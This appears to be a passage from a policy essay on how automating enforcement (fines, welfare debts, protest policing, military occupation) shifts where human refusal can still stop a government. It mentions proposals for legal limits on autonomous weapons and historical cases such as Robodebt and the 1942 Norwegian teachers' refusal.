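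According to Forethought, only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the Pentagon could withdraw it at any time. Forethought proposes adding limits to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. Given the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic, a refusal that Congress required would also have a stronger legal basis than one a supplier chose. None of this would restrain an autocrat who bought or built weapons without such limits.

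### Fines, debts, protests and occupations

The answer also depends on what a government is trying to enforce, partly because automation does not proceed in the same order everywhere.

| Kind of enforcement | Most automated so far | Where people could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic fines | Detection and identification | Drivers who refuse to pay; bailiffs |
| Welfare debts | Calculating and collecting the debt | Officials who check evidence; courts |
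| Mass protest | Identifying people afterwards | Police and soldiers in the street |
| Military occupation | Watching and killing from the air | Troops on the ground; local officials |

Traffic fines fit the ordering claim well. Officials have little power to stop the process, because an ordinary case barely involves them. Drivers have more power to stop it, because bailiffs can visit only a few of those who refuse to pay.

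With welfare debts, the decision is the critical step, because the agency can often collect the money without the debtor's cooperation. Under Robodebt, an official who could refuse to raise a debt would have protected people more than a bailiff who refused to visit them.

Physical force decides the outcome of a mass protest, because fines take effect too slowly for a government that wants the street cleared the same night. The government needs enough police or soldiers to act together, and refusals to follow orders are most likely to spread among them at that point.

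Military occupation reverses much of the order. An army can already use drones to watch a town and kill people in it, while people still do most of the adjudication and administration. Holding the territory takes far more people than watching or attacking it. The RAND analyst James Quinlivan estimated that difficult stability operations need about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 100,000 for a population of five million. Drones could reduce the number who patrol, but an occupier that wants working schools, ports and tax offices also needs the inhabitants to cooperate.

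In 1942, the government that ruled Norway under German occupation ordered teachers to join a fascist teachers' union, and most refused. It arrested about 1,000 of them and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic, but eventually released them and abandoned the plan. Armed drones would not have solved the government's problem, because it needed the teachers to teach.
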